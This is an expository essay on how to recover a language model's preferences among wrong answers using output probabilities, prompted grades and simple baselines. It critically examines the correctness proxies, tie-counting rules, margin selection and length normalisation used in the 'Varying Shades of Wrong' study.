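# Recovering a Language Model's Preferences Among Wrong Answers: Output Probabilities, Prompted Judgements and Simple Baselines

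## Wrong answers that differ in how wrong they are

Many of a language model's answers to hard questions are wrong, and the wrong answers to one question are seldom all equally bad. Suppose a model is asked for the shortest route between two junctions in a small road network, and the shortest route has length 5. One of the model's answers is a route of length 8 and another is a route of length 11. Both are wrong, but the first is better because it is shorter.

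Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, used this example to introduce the wrong-over-wrong preference, which is a judgement that one incorrect answer is less wrong than another incorrect answer to the same question. They write it as a function of a question $q$ and two wrong answers $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) \in \{1, 0, -1\}$$

A value of 1 means that $a_1$ is less wrong, −1 means that $a_2$ is less wrong, and 0 means that the two can't be ranked because of ambiguity or uncertainty. If $a_1$ is the route of length 8 and $a_2$ is the route of length 11, the function returns 1. Swapping the two routes gives −1. Two different routes of length 8 give 0.

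The definition ignores the size of the difference, so 8 against 11 and 8 against 800 both give 1. It also compares only two answers at a time. A method that scores each answer and compares the scores will always produce a consistent ranking, because if 8 ranks above 9 and 9 above 11, then 8 must rank above 11. Judging each pair separately can instead produce a cycle, with 8 above 9, 9 above 11 and 11 above 8. The value 0 can mean either that two answers are equally wrong or that it is unclear which is more wrong. Yao and colleagues note that in disputes about politics or identity, two wrong statements may not be comparable at all.

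In the routes example, anyone who knows that the answer is 5 can work out which wrong answer is less wrong by simple arithmetic. Researchers test the methods using computable scores of this kind, called correctness proxies. The hard part is getting the same judgement from a model without supplying the correct answer.

### What a language model exposes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for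 "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes a new set of probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, it writes the same answer every time. Usually it samples instead, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so ten attempts at one question may produce several different answers. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how evenly the probability is spread. In the four-word case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to 0.25. Sampling is also how researchers collect wrong answers. Yao and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and discarded the correct ones.

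The probability of a token given its context is, as Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, put it, the fundamental unit of what these models compute. The probability of a whole string follows by multiplication. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Darwin", after "Charles", a probability of 0.9. The string "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.72. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people add logarithms instead:

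$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. For "Charles Darwin" the sum is −0.22 − 0.11 = −0.33. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less probable strings. Many papers flip the sign and report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is 0.33 in this case, so a lower NLL means a more probable string. One can also score an answer the model did not write by feeding it in token by token and reading off the probability the model assigns to each token.

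Anyone can perform that last operation on a model whose weights are public, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet choose what to return. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, describes a service that returns only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model has just written, along with a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. Even this much has become harder to get. Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists what the main closed models return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini returned log-probabilities at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them.

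Every model returns text. Developers train chat models further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so when a user submits a prompt (the input text) such as "Which of these two routes is closer to the shortest?", the model answers with a verdict. The verdict is also a string of tokens with probabilities, but they are the probabilities of the words in a judgement about the routes, not of the routes themselves. Hu and Levy illustrate the difference with grammar. One can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the same words inside a question and ask which word is likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but real models may not.

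The generator is the model that produced the wrong answers, and the evaluator is the model whose probabilities or judgements rank them. One model can fill both roles, as when GPT-4o ranks routes it proposed itself. If a small model proposed the routes instead, GPT-4o is assessing text it might never have written.

### Three orderings of the same two answers

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that the model assigns 8 a higher probability than 11, that the model judges 8 to be the better answer, and that 8 is the better answer. The evidence for each comes from a different kind of test.

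| Ordering | How to obtain it | Requires the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which wrong answer the model is likelier to produce | Compare log-probabilities, or count how often each answer turns up in repeated samples | No |
| Which wrong answer the model calls better when asked | Prompt it to choose between them, or to grade each one | No |
| Which wrong answer is closer to the truth | Measure each against the known answer, 5 | Yes |

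Suppose the route of length 11 is a single long road and the route of length 8 consists of four short ones. A model that tends to take the direct road will write 11 more often. When asked to compare the two routes, the same model might add up the lengths and choose 8, or it might choose 11 again without adding them up.

Calibration doesn't constrain how a model divides probability among wrong answers, although it is the usual starting point for arguing that more probable answers should be closer to correct. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. For such a model, a more probable answer is more likely to be correct, but this doesn't help to compare two answers already known to be wrong. If the model gives the correct answer 60%, it could give most of the remaining 40% to near misses or to whichever mistake is most common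 in its training text, and only an experiment can show which it does.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) also gives a general reason for caution. In its analysis, a string's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. The first factor can outweigh the second. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Hu and colleagues therefore compare only sentences that carry nearly the same message, so that the first factor cancels. Two wrong answers rarely allow this, because a route of length 8 and a route of length 11 go through different places and so carry different messages. The account was tested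 on grammar and not on factual error, but the same problem seems to apply to wrong answers, since one may be likely just because it is commonplace.

A language model may reject an answer it is likely to produce, or accept one it is unlikely to produce. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found that for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, "fruit" is the most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. It agrees that poodles are mammals, though it is rather unlikely to finish "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Rodriguez and colleagues treat producing and judging as different problems, since producing an answer means selecting from an enormous set of strings and judging one means selecting from a handful. They use "generator" for prompts that ask for an answer, not for a separate model. They measure agreement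 between producing and judging over all candidate answers, and then over the wrong candidates alone. The second measurement is needed because a model that separates right answers from wrong ones in both modes will show good overall agreement even if its two orderings of the wrong answers are barely related. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, express the preferences shown in producing and in judging as differences between log-probabilities, so that one can correlate them item by item.

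Even measuring closeness to the truth requires choosing whether to judge the final answer or the reasoning behind it. Suppose the answer 11 came from a sound search with one addition error, and the answer 8 came from a guess. The final number is closer with 8, but 11 is arguably less wrong because the reasoning was better, and a teacher might well mark it higher. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that scores computed from the final answer can overlook the steps that led to it.

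### Who wants such an ordering

Teachers rank wrong answers when they give partial credit. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six configurations of recent models grade an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. Under the first set of instructions, the models sometimes deducted points harshly and missed valid partial reasoning. Instructions to give partial credit more freely brought the marks closer to the human ones for every model family. A model and a human can disagree widely about the same answer. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes an answer on electromagnetism with a wrong value substituted partway through. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker thought it spoiled everything after it and gave 1, though another human might have marked it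 differently.

A wrong-over-wrong preference requires less of a grader than a mark does. Two graders can give every answer a different mark and still rank the answers in the same order, if one grader is merely stricter. But graders may also disagree on the order, especially when the problem is too hard for them. In tests on mathematical proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that an evaluator that struggles to solve a problem is also worse at assessing partial progress on it without a reference solution. This is a problem because an ordering of wrong answers would be most useful where nobody can reliably find the right one.

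Designers of multiple-choice tests, by contrast, want wrong options, known as distractors, that tempt students who hold a particular misconception. A tempting option need not be close to the truth. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) uses 3,202 four-option questions with records of students' answers. It compares the students' choices among the three wrong options with the probabilities that models gave to the letters of those options. The correlations were moderate, between 0.28 and 0.37. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong option about half the time or slightly more, compared with a third for a random pick among the three. The first ordering, by likelihood, is the useful one for choosing distractors, and a model that ranked them by closeness to the truth could do worse.

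People who train models probably have the most to gain. A common form of training takes pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the model to favour the better one. The better answer is usually a correct one, which somebody has to supply. For some tasks nobody can, or only at great expense. Yao and colleagues mention theorem proving, and *UQ* (2025) collects unsolved questions, so candidate answers have to be sifted without an answer key. Wrong answers are plentiful and easy to produce, and if a model could rank them reliably, they could serve as training pairs. There is some evidence that such pairs are useful. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), training on pairs of two incorrect answers still improved a model's mathematics.

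Yao and colleagues at the University of Washington, the University of Texas at Austin and the Allen Institute for AI asked whether language models can produce reliable preferences among wrong answers, and whether training on those preferences helps. For the first question, they compared five methods. The simplest prefers the longer text, on the theory that more written-out reasoning goes with a better attempt. The second prefers the more frequent answer. If six samples give 11, 10, 8, 8, 11 and 8, it prefers 8 to 11 because 8 appears three times and 11 twice. The third prefers the answer whose text has the higher probability under the evaluator model. The last two use prompts. One shows the evaluator both answers and asks which is better, and the other asks it to grade each answer from 0 to 5 and compares the grades, say 4 for the route of length 8 and 2 for the route of length 11. The main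 experiments used Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as both generators and evaluators, though much stronger models have since replaced all three.

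## Building the test set and measuring success

Testing whether a model can rank wrong answers requires wrong answers in a known order, so the test questions must have an answer key. Yao and colleagues used four tasks in their main experiments. They took 625 questions each from Knowledge Crosswords, which asks the solver to fill gaps in a small web of facts; COM2, a multiple-choice test of common sense; and a task that asks for a biography of a named person. The fourth task used 380 shortest-path questions from NLGraph, a collection of problems about networks. They used chess puzzles and harder network problems as a tougher test.

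The procedure for each question runs as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the generator at temperature 1.0, each up to 1,024 tokens long. If the question is multiple choice, put the options in random order.
2. Compare the answers with the key and discard the correct ones.
3. Form every possible pair of the answers that remain.
4. Apply a method to each pair and check its verdict against the order given by the correctness proxy.

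If $k$ of the ten answers to a question are wrong, they form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Ten wrong answers give 45 pairs, four give 6, and one gives none, so most of a generator's pairs come from questions it nearly always fails. Each generator also has its own test set. A stronger generator fails on fewer questions, and presumably harder ones, so a difference between accuracy on GPT-4o's wrong answers and accuracy on Llama 3 8B's may come partly from the questions.

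Step 2 doesn't suit biographies, which have no single right answer to match. For their training experiments, Yao and colleagues called a biography correct if sources supported more than 90% of its facts. By that standard, Llama 3 8B got 2.7% of its biographies right before further training.

### The correctness proxies

A correctness proxy $p(a \mid q)$ gives each answer a number, and the sign of the difference between two numbers gives the order of the pair:

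$$\hat f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(p(a_1 \mid q) - p(a_2 \mid q)\big)$$

Yao and colleagues call this the silver preference because nobody has a gold standard. It can't replace the methods under test because most proxies need either the right answer or a model trained on right answers.

| Task | Proxy for one answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Correctly filled blanks ÷ 3 |
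| NLGraph, shortest path | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert w_a - w_{gt}\rvert}{w_{worst} - w_{gt}}$ |
| Biographies | Supported facts ÷ all facts stated (FActScore) |
| COM2 | Plausibility from 0 to 1, according to the Vera model |
| Chess puzzles | Win rate after the move, as predicted by the Stockfish engine |

In the path formula, $w_a$ is the length of the route in the answer, $w_{gt}$ is the length of the shortest route, and $w_{worst}$ is the length of the longest route that visits no junction twice. Suppose the shortest route has length 5 and the longest has length 15. A route of length 8 is 3 too long out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.7. A route of length 11 is 6 too long, so it scores 0.4. Dividing by the largest possible excess puts large and small networks on one scale, which helps when averaging scores over many questions, but it doesn't change which of two answers to the same question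 scores higher.

Route length is a sensible proxy for ranking wrong routes, but other proxies can rank them differently. In one network that Yao and colleagues print, the shortest route from node 0 to node 4 is 0→3→4, with length 4. Two wrong routes are 0→2→4, with length 5, and 0→2→3→4, with length 6, so 0→2→4 ranks higher by length. Counting the roads shared with the shortest route would reverse that order, because 0→2→3→4 shares the last road and 0→2→4 shares none. Neither proxy measures the reasoning behind the answer.

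For the harder network problems, the proxy is the negative of the distance between the final number and the correct one, so higher is better. Some of these problems ask for the maximum flow, the most that a network can carry between two points. If the maximum is 10, the answers 8 and 12 get the same score, even though the network can carry 8 but not 12.

The score for *Knowledge Crosswords* comes from Ding, Feng and colleagues (2023), who built the puzzles from YAGO, a large database of encyclopaedic facts, by hiding some of the names in a group of linked facts. They searched the database for every possible solution and kept only puzzles that had exactly one. This matters here because a second valid solution would count as a wrong answer. In the original format, the solver picks a name for each blank separately. Yao and colleagues kept puzzles with three blanks and turned them into questions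 with four options, each a complete set of three names, so wrong answers can score only 0, 1/3 or 2/3.

One of the puzzles shows how much depends on counting blanks. Blank 1 is a film that Julien Temple directed. Blank 3 is a film for which Miles Goodman wrote the music and in which Jason Alexander acted. Blank 2 is an actor who appears in both films. The solution is *Earth Girls Are Easy*, Damon Wayans and *Blankman*. Now take two wrong answers:

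- Answer A has *Earth Girls Are Easy* and Damon Wayans but the wrong third film. It fills two blanks correctly and scores 2/3.
- Answer B has *Blankman*, the wrong first film, and a different actor who really was in *Blankman*. It fills one blank correctly and scores 1/3.

A solution to the puzzle must satisfy five facts, one about a director, one about a composer and three about actors in films. Answer A satisfies two, that Temple directed the first film and that Wayans acted in it. Answer B satisfies three, because Goodman, Alexander and the substitute actor all worked on *Blankman*. B therefore scores higher if we count facts instead of blanks. Ding and colleagues choose the wrong names for their hardest puzzles so that each name satisfies at least one stated fact. Counting blanks gives these near misses no more credit than names picked at random.

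FActScore breaks a biography into single facts, checks each against passages from Wikipedia, and reports the share that are supported. Every fact counts equally. Llama 3 8B's biography of the Brazilian president Lula invents a 1994 conviction for corruption, and another biography calls him Brazil's 34th president when he was the 35th. Most readers would think the invented conviction far worse. The score also favours saying less. A biography with ten facts and one error scores 0.9, while one with fifty facts and ten errors scores 0.8, even though it gives the reader forty correct facts instead of nine. This is a problem for any test of whether longer answers are better.

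The COM2 proxy is the weakest of the five because it doesn't measure distance from the right answer. Vera is a language model trained to judge whether a statement is plausible, so preference accuracy on COM2 measures agreement between two models. They may agree because both are right or because both learned the same misconception. Yao and colleagues restricted the task to two kinds of question on which they found Vera more accurate. This probably helps, but it also means that Vera's accuracy influenced which questions were included in the test.

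Stockfish is a model too, but it plays chess far better than the models it grades, so its rankings of moves deserve more trust. Language models often gave illegal moves when asked to solve these beginner-level puzzles, so Yao and colleagues had Stockfish list its four best moves and asked the models to choose among them. The three wrong options are therefore the moves Stockfish ranked second, third and fourth. But in some positions their win rates may hardly differ, so the "less wrong" move would be only slightly better than the other.

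A faulty proxy usually makes a good evaluator look worse than it is. Suppose the evaluator agrees with the true order on a share $a$ of pairs, the proxy agrees with it on a share $r$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

An evaluator that is right 80% of the time scores 74% when measured with a proxy that is right 90% of the time, and 68% with a proxy that is right 80% of the time. Even a perfect evaluator can't score above the proxy's own accuracy, $r$. If the evaluator and the proxy make related mistakes, as they could easily do with Vera, the measured score can be too high. Using several different proxies, as Yao and colleagues did, gives some protection, because a method that does well on blanks, routes and biographies is unlikely to do so only because of the quirks of one proxy.

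### Preference accuracy, margins and coverage

Preference accuracy is the fraction of counted pairs on which the method and the proxy give the same order. If $D$ is the set of counted pairs and $f$ is the method's verdict, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,a_1,\,a_2)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \hat f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q)\big]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. A method that always gives a verdict, at random, scores about 0.5.

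Every pair counts equally, however large the gap between its answers. A pair of biographies with FActScores of 0.71 and 0.70 counts as much as a pair with 0.9 and 0.1, although one misjudged fact could reverse the order of the closer pair. Researchers who test automatic measures of translation quality have had the same problem with human scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that the organisers of the field's annual contest at one time counted only pairs whose human scores were far apart, so that the order was reliable.

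Yao and colleagues instead select pairs by margin, the gap between the method's own scores for the two answers. The score is the grade for prompted grades, the NLL for log-probabilities, and the length for the length baseline. M100 means all pairs, M50 the half with the largest margins, and M10 the tenth with the largest margins. Grades of 5 and 1 probably indicate more confidence in the order than grades of 3 and 2. Selecting by margin requires no answer key, so it also works on questions nobody can answer.

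Accuracy at a margin means little without coverage, the fraction of all pairs for which the method's verdict is kept, because a method can become more accurate by skipping hard pairs. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, an automatic measure that gives translations finely graded scores. They rounded its scores into a few broad bands, which only discarded information, yet the reported correlation with human marks rose substantially. When all the translations of a sentence fell in one band, the usual correlation was undefined, so the sentence dropped out of the average.

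Whether low coverage matters depends on the use. Someone collecting training pairs can discard nine in ten because wrong answers are easy to produce, but a teacher has to mark every script. A fair comparison of two methods should hold coverage equal. Preferably, it should also check the pairs that both methods kept, since the top tenth by grade and the top tenth by NLL may have few pairs in common.

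### How to count a tie

Prompted grades often tie because a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 5 has only six values, and two poor answers can easily both get a 2. Deutsch and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when prompted to score translations, gave equal scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model and the languages. Two measures with continuous scores tied on at most 1.3% of pairs. Log-probabilities are also continuous, so they should almost never tie.

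Suppose a method judges ten pairs, gets three right and one wrong, and ties on the other six. There are three common ways to count:

| Treatment of the six ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.30 |
| Give half credit | (3 + 3) ÷ 10 | 0.60 |
| Leave them out | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |

If a method decides a fraction $c$ of the pairs and is right on a fraction $d$ of those, its accuracy is $cd$ when ties count as errors, $cd + (1-c)/2$ when they get half credit, and $d$ when they are left out. Half credit equals the average result of tossing a coin for each tie, so it is the natural choice if every pair must have a verdict, and it keeps chance at 0.5. Leaving ties out is reasonable if coverage is reported alongside accuracy. When ties count as errors, 0.5 no longer means chance. A method that ties on six pairs in ten and guesses the rest would score 0.2, and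 a reader used to 0.5 as chance might conclude that it ranks answers backwards.

The annual translation contest has used all three rules. Its organisers reported versions of Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. In the versions that Deutsch and colleagues list, the 2010 rule penalises ties as errors, the 2013 rule leaves them out, and the 2014 rule counts them as neutral. On the ten pairs above, these versions give −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Adding 1 to each and halving the result gives the table's figures of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.60.

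Yao and colleagues' description suggests that they leave ties out. They write that they ignore tied pairs when building their set of preferences, and their accuracy formula averages over that set. Their pseudocode is less clear, because the line that stores a pair comes after the check for a tie and applies to every pair. The results suggest that, for grades, ties were counted as errors. When GPT-3.5 graded GPT-4o's wrong answers to Knowledge Crosswords, accuracy was 0.132 on all pairs and exactly double, 0.264, on the half with the largest gaps. These figures fit 14 correct verdicts out of 106 pairs, and the same 14 out of 53. The discarded half therefore contained no correct verdicts, as one would expect under this rule if those pairs were ties. Leaving those ties out would have made the two figures equal, and giving them half credit would have raised the first to 0.38.

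Another result fits this reading. A version of Gemma-7B, a small Google model, scored exactly 0.000 on Knowledge Crosswords and COM2 after training on FLAN, a set of instructions. Yao and colleagues say it couldn't follow the grading instructions on those tasks. Random verdicts would have scored about 0.5, but a model that judges every pair of answers a tie scores zero if ties count as errors.

Tied grades count as mistakes, but inconsistent pairwise verdicts appear to be left out of the accuracy calculation. The order-consistency filter keeps a verdict only if the evaluator picks the same answer after the two swap places, and GPT-3.5 did so for just 12.8% of pairs. Its accuracy after filtering was 0.536, but it could have been no higher than 0.128 if the rejected verdicts had counted as errors.

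This puts grades at a disadvantage whenever ties are common. With GPT-4o as evaluator, filtered pairwise prompting has an overall accuracy of 0.624, compared with 0.393 for grading on all pairs. But the filter kept only 59.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and counting the rest as errors would lower 0.624 to about 0.37, so the apparent lead of pairwise prompting comes from the tie rule. Much of the improvement in grading accuracy from M100 to M10 has the same cause, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from wrong answers that received equal grades.

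Proxy scores can also tie. If ten wrong answers are spread over three wrong options, at least 12 of the 45 pairs must contain two answers that chose the same option and therefore tie. The length baseline would still choose between them, since two explanations rarely have equal length, and each choice would be marked wrong. Guessing on the other 33 pairs would then give a score of about 0.37. The baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on Knowledge Crosswords, so the authors seem to have removed pairs with tied proxy scores before counting.

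If tied pairs are removed, a method gets no credit for recognising that two answers are equally wrong. Deutsch and colleagues propose keeping these pairs and giving credit for a tie when the human marks also tie. This would disadvantage measures with continuous scores, which almost never produce a tie, so Deutsch and colleagues add a step called tie calibration. It treats scores closer than some threshold as equal and picks the threshold that gives the best agreement with the human marks. The same could be done with log-probabilities if the threshold were chosen on a separate set of questions.

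### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten wrong answers form 45 pairs, and each answer appears in nine of them. If an evaluator grades the worst answer above all the others, that one mistake makes nine verdicts wrong. If it misunderstands the question, it may get nearly all 45 wrong. The usual formula for an error bar assumes that the verdicts are independent, so here it would make the results look much more certain than they are.

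A standard correction divides the number of pairs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs from the same question. With 100 questions, 45 pairs per question and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the divisor is 9.8, so the 4,500 pairs carry about as much information as 459 independent ones. If accuracy is near 0.5, the correction widens the 95% error bar from ±1.5 to ±4.6 percentage points. In practice, one can avoid guessing $\rho$ by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs that belong to each, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the error bar. To compare two methods, one computes the difference between their accuracies on each resampled set of questions.

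Pooling all pairs also gives the most weight to questions with the most wrong answers. Averaging within each question first would weight the questions equally. Translation researchers can do something similar by computing a correlation for each source sentence and then averaging. Yao and colleagues pool all pairs, and their overall figures weight each task by its number of pairs. They describe most of their results as significantly better than guessing, but their tables have no error bars.

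This may change little for the large groups of pairs, but it could matter more for GPT-4o's wrong answers to Knowledge Crosswords. With three wrong options, ten answers to one question can form at most 33 pairs with different proxy scores, so the 106 pairs could come from as few as four questions. M10 leaves about ten pairs, so a single verdict changes accuracy by about ten percentage points. Accuracies on those ten pairs range from 0.2 to 0.8 across methods and evaluators, and random guessing would fall within that range 98% of the time.

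## Reading the order from output probabilities

One can rank wrong answers without asking the evaluator to judge anything, by feeding it each answer and comparing the probabilities. Yao and colleagues score an answer by its negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q) = -\sum_{t \in a} \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in its context. The rule prefers the answer with the lower NLL:

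$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(a_2 \mid q) - \mathrm{NLL}(a_1 \mid q)\big)$$

Ranking ten wrong answers by output probability takes ten passes through the model, whereas comparing them in pairs takes 45 prompts, or 90 if one shows each pair in both orders.

Yao and colleagues justify the rule by calibration, which doesn't constrain the order of wrong answers. The rule therefore also needs the assumption that the model's errors cluster around the truth. This is plausible for some questions. For example, a model that has only partly learned the date of a battle may spread its probability over the neighbouring years, and close dates will then get more probability than distant ones.

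### Sum or mean

Summing the NLL over tokens penalises longer answers, because every extra token adds to the total. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, which can reverse the order of two answers. For example, a wrong answer with three tokens of probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a lower total NLL than one with six tokens of probability 0.7 each, but a higher NLL per token.

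| Answer | Sum (NLL) | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens: 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Six tokens: 0.7 each | 2.14 | 0.36 |

The three-token answer beats the six-token answer on the sum but loses to it on the mean. The mean is also biased, because it favours padding. If we add ten tokens of boilerplate, each with a probability of 0.95, to the three-token answer, its sum rises to 2.23 but its mean falls to 0.17. It now beats the six-token answer on the mean, even though it is as wrong as before.

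Yao and colleagues' formula is a sum, but the values they report look like means. They give an NLL of 0.512 for a biography of Lula several hundred words long. If that were a sum, the model would have a 60% chance ($e^{-0.512}$) of writing exactly that biography. As a mean, it implies a typical token probability of 0.60, which is unremarkable. A 700-token text with that mean would have a sum of 358.

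Their calibration results also suggest that they averaged NLLs over tokens rather than summing them. They turn each NLL into a confidence between 0 and 1 and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Llama 3 8B got 14.2% of the shortest-path questions right and had an ECE of 0.649. Confidences computed from sums would be close to zero for answers that include written-out reasoning, so the ECE could hardly exceed the accuracy of 0.142. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.649 implies an average confidence of about 0.79. One shortest-path answer they print has an NLL of 0.255, which as a mean corresponds to a confidence of 0.77. So they almost certainly averaged for calibration, and presumably for the rankings too. Anyone who implements the printed formula is probably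 running a different method from theirs.

Neither version is better in general. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared them on multiple-choice tests by having models pick the option with the best score. With the largest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on an easy set of school science questions.

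Holtzman and colleagues offer two explanations for why averaging sometimes helps. Models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so longer answers lose more probability overall. Alternatively, dividing by length may roughly correct for how rare a string is, since longer strings tend to be rarer. Both explanations concern the choice of a right answer, and neither predicts whether the sum or the mean ranks wrong answers better. A simple check is to compute both. If many verdicts change, those verdicts depend on answer length.

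### How much of the answer to score

Yao and colleagues' formula covers every token in the answer, including the reasoning. One answer to a Knowledge Crosswords puzzle has a long paragraph of reasoning about the clues before the final choice, B. Suppose such an answer has 300 tokens of reasoning with a mean NLL of 0.15, or 45 in total. If the probability of the final letter drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the sum rises by only 1.1 and the mean by less than 0.004. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how predictable the wording of the reasoning is. Two answers that choose the same wrong option will also get different scores, although they are equally wrong by any proxy based on the final answer.

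Scoring only the final letter doesn't solve this. Once the reasoning has ruled out every option except B, the letter B has a probability near 1, however bad an answer it is. What one would like to know is the probability of a final answer $x$ over all the reasoning $r$ that might lead to it:

$$P(x \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(x \mid q, r)$$

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum the probability of $x$ over all of them. The frequency baseline estimates this total by sampling many answers and counting how many end in $x$. One can instead have the model answer immediately and score that answer. This takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but on a shortest-path question it measures what the model would guess without adding up any road lengths.

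### Wordings that compete

Even a short final answer can usually be worded in several ways, and each wording takes probability from the others. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a correct answer but isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it gets little probability, and "puddle" may get more.

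Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt $d$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

Suppose the question is again who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the wrong answers are Isaac Newton and Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace is arguably less wrong, since he arrived at natural selection independently. But his full name is a rare string, and the model splits his probability between it and variants such as "Wallace" and "A. R. Wallace". Say the model gives "Isaac Newton" a probability of 0.006 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral prompt, and gives "Alfred Russel Wallace" 0.004 and 0.00001. Newton ranks higher on raw probability, but Wallace ranks higher after the correction, because the question makes his name 400 times as likely and Newton's only six times as likely.

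With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 61.0% to 66.7%, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. Holtzman and colleagues also tested their explanation by reversing some questions. In the original order, the model had to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed order, they put each cause first and scored the words "the bar closed", so that the scored string was always the same and different wordings could not compete for probability. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, and changing the time to 3:30 lowered it to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, both causes gave "the bar closed" a log-probability of about −12.

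A factor of that size is a serious problem for wrong answers, because it could easily exceed the difference the ranking is supposed to detect. Names and phrases are more vulnerable to this than routes and numbers, since "11" has few other wordings.

The correction can also introduce an error. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction penalises any answer that suits many questions, since such an answer is already likely after the neutral prompt. The corrected score measures how specific an answer is to a question, and a wrong answer can be specific to a question without being nearly right.

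Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out that competition can't change the model's choice if the probability left over for strings other than the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if that 0.10 belonged entirely to other words for a puddle, the puddle's total would be only 0.45.

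The same test is much harder to pass for two wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.90, the wrong answers have 0.03 and 0.01, and 0.06 is left over. The leftover is too small to change which answer ranks first, but it could reverse the order of the wrong answers, which are only 0.02 apart.

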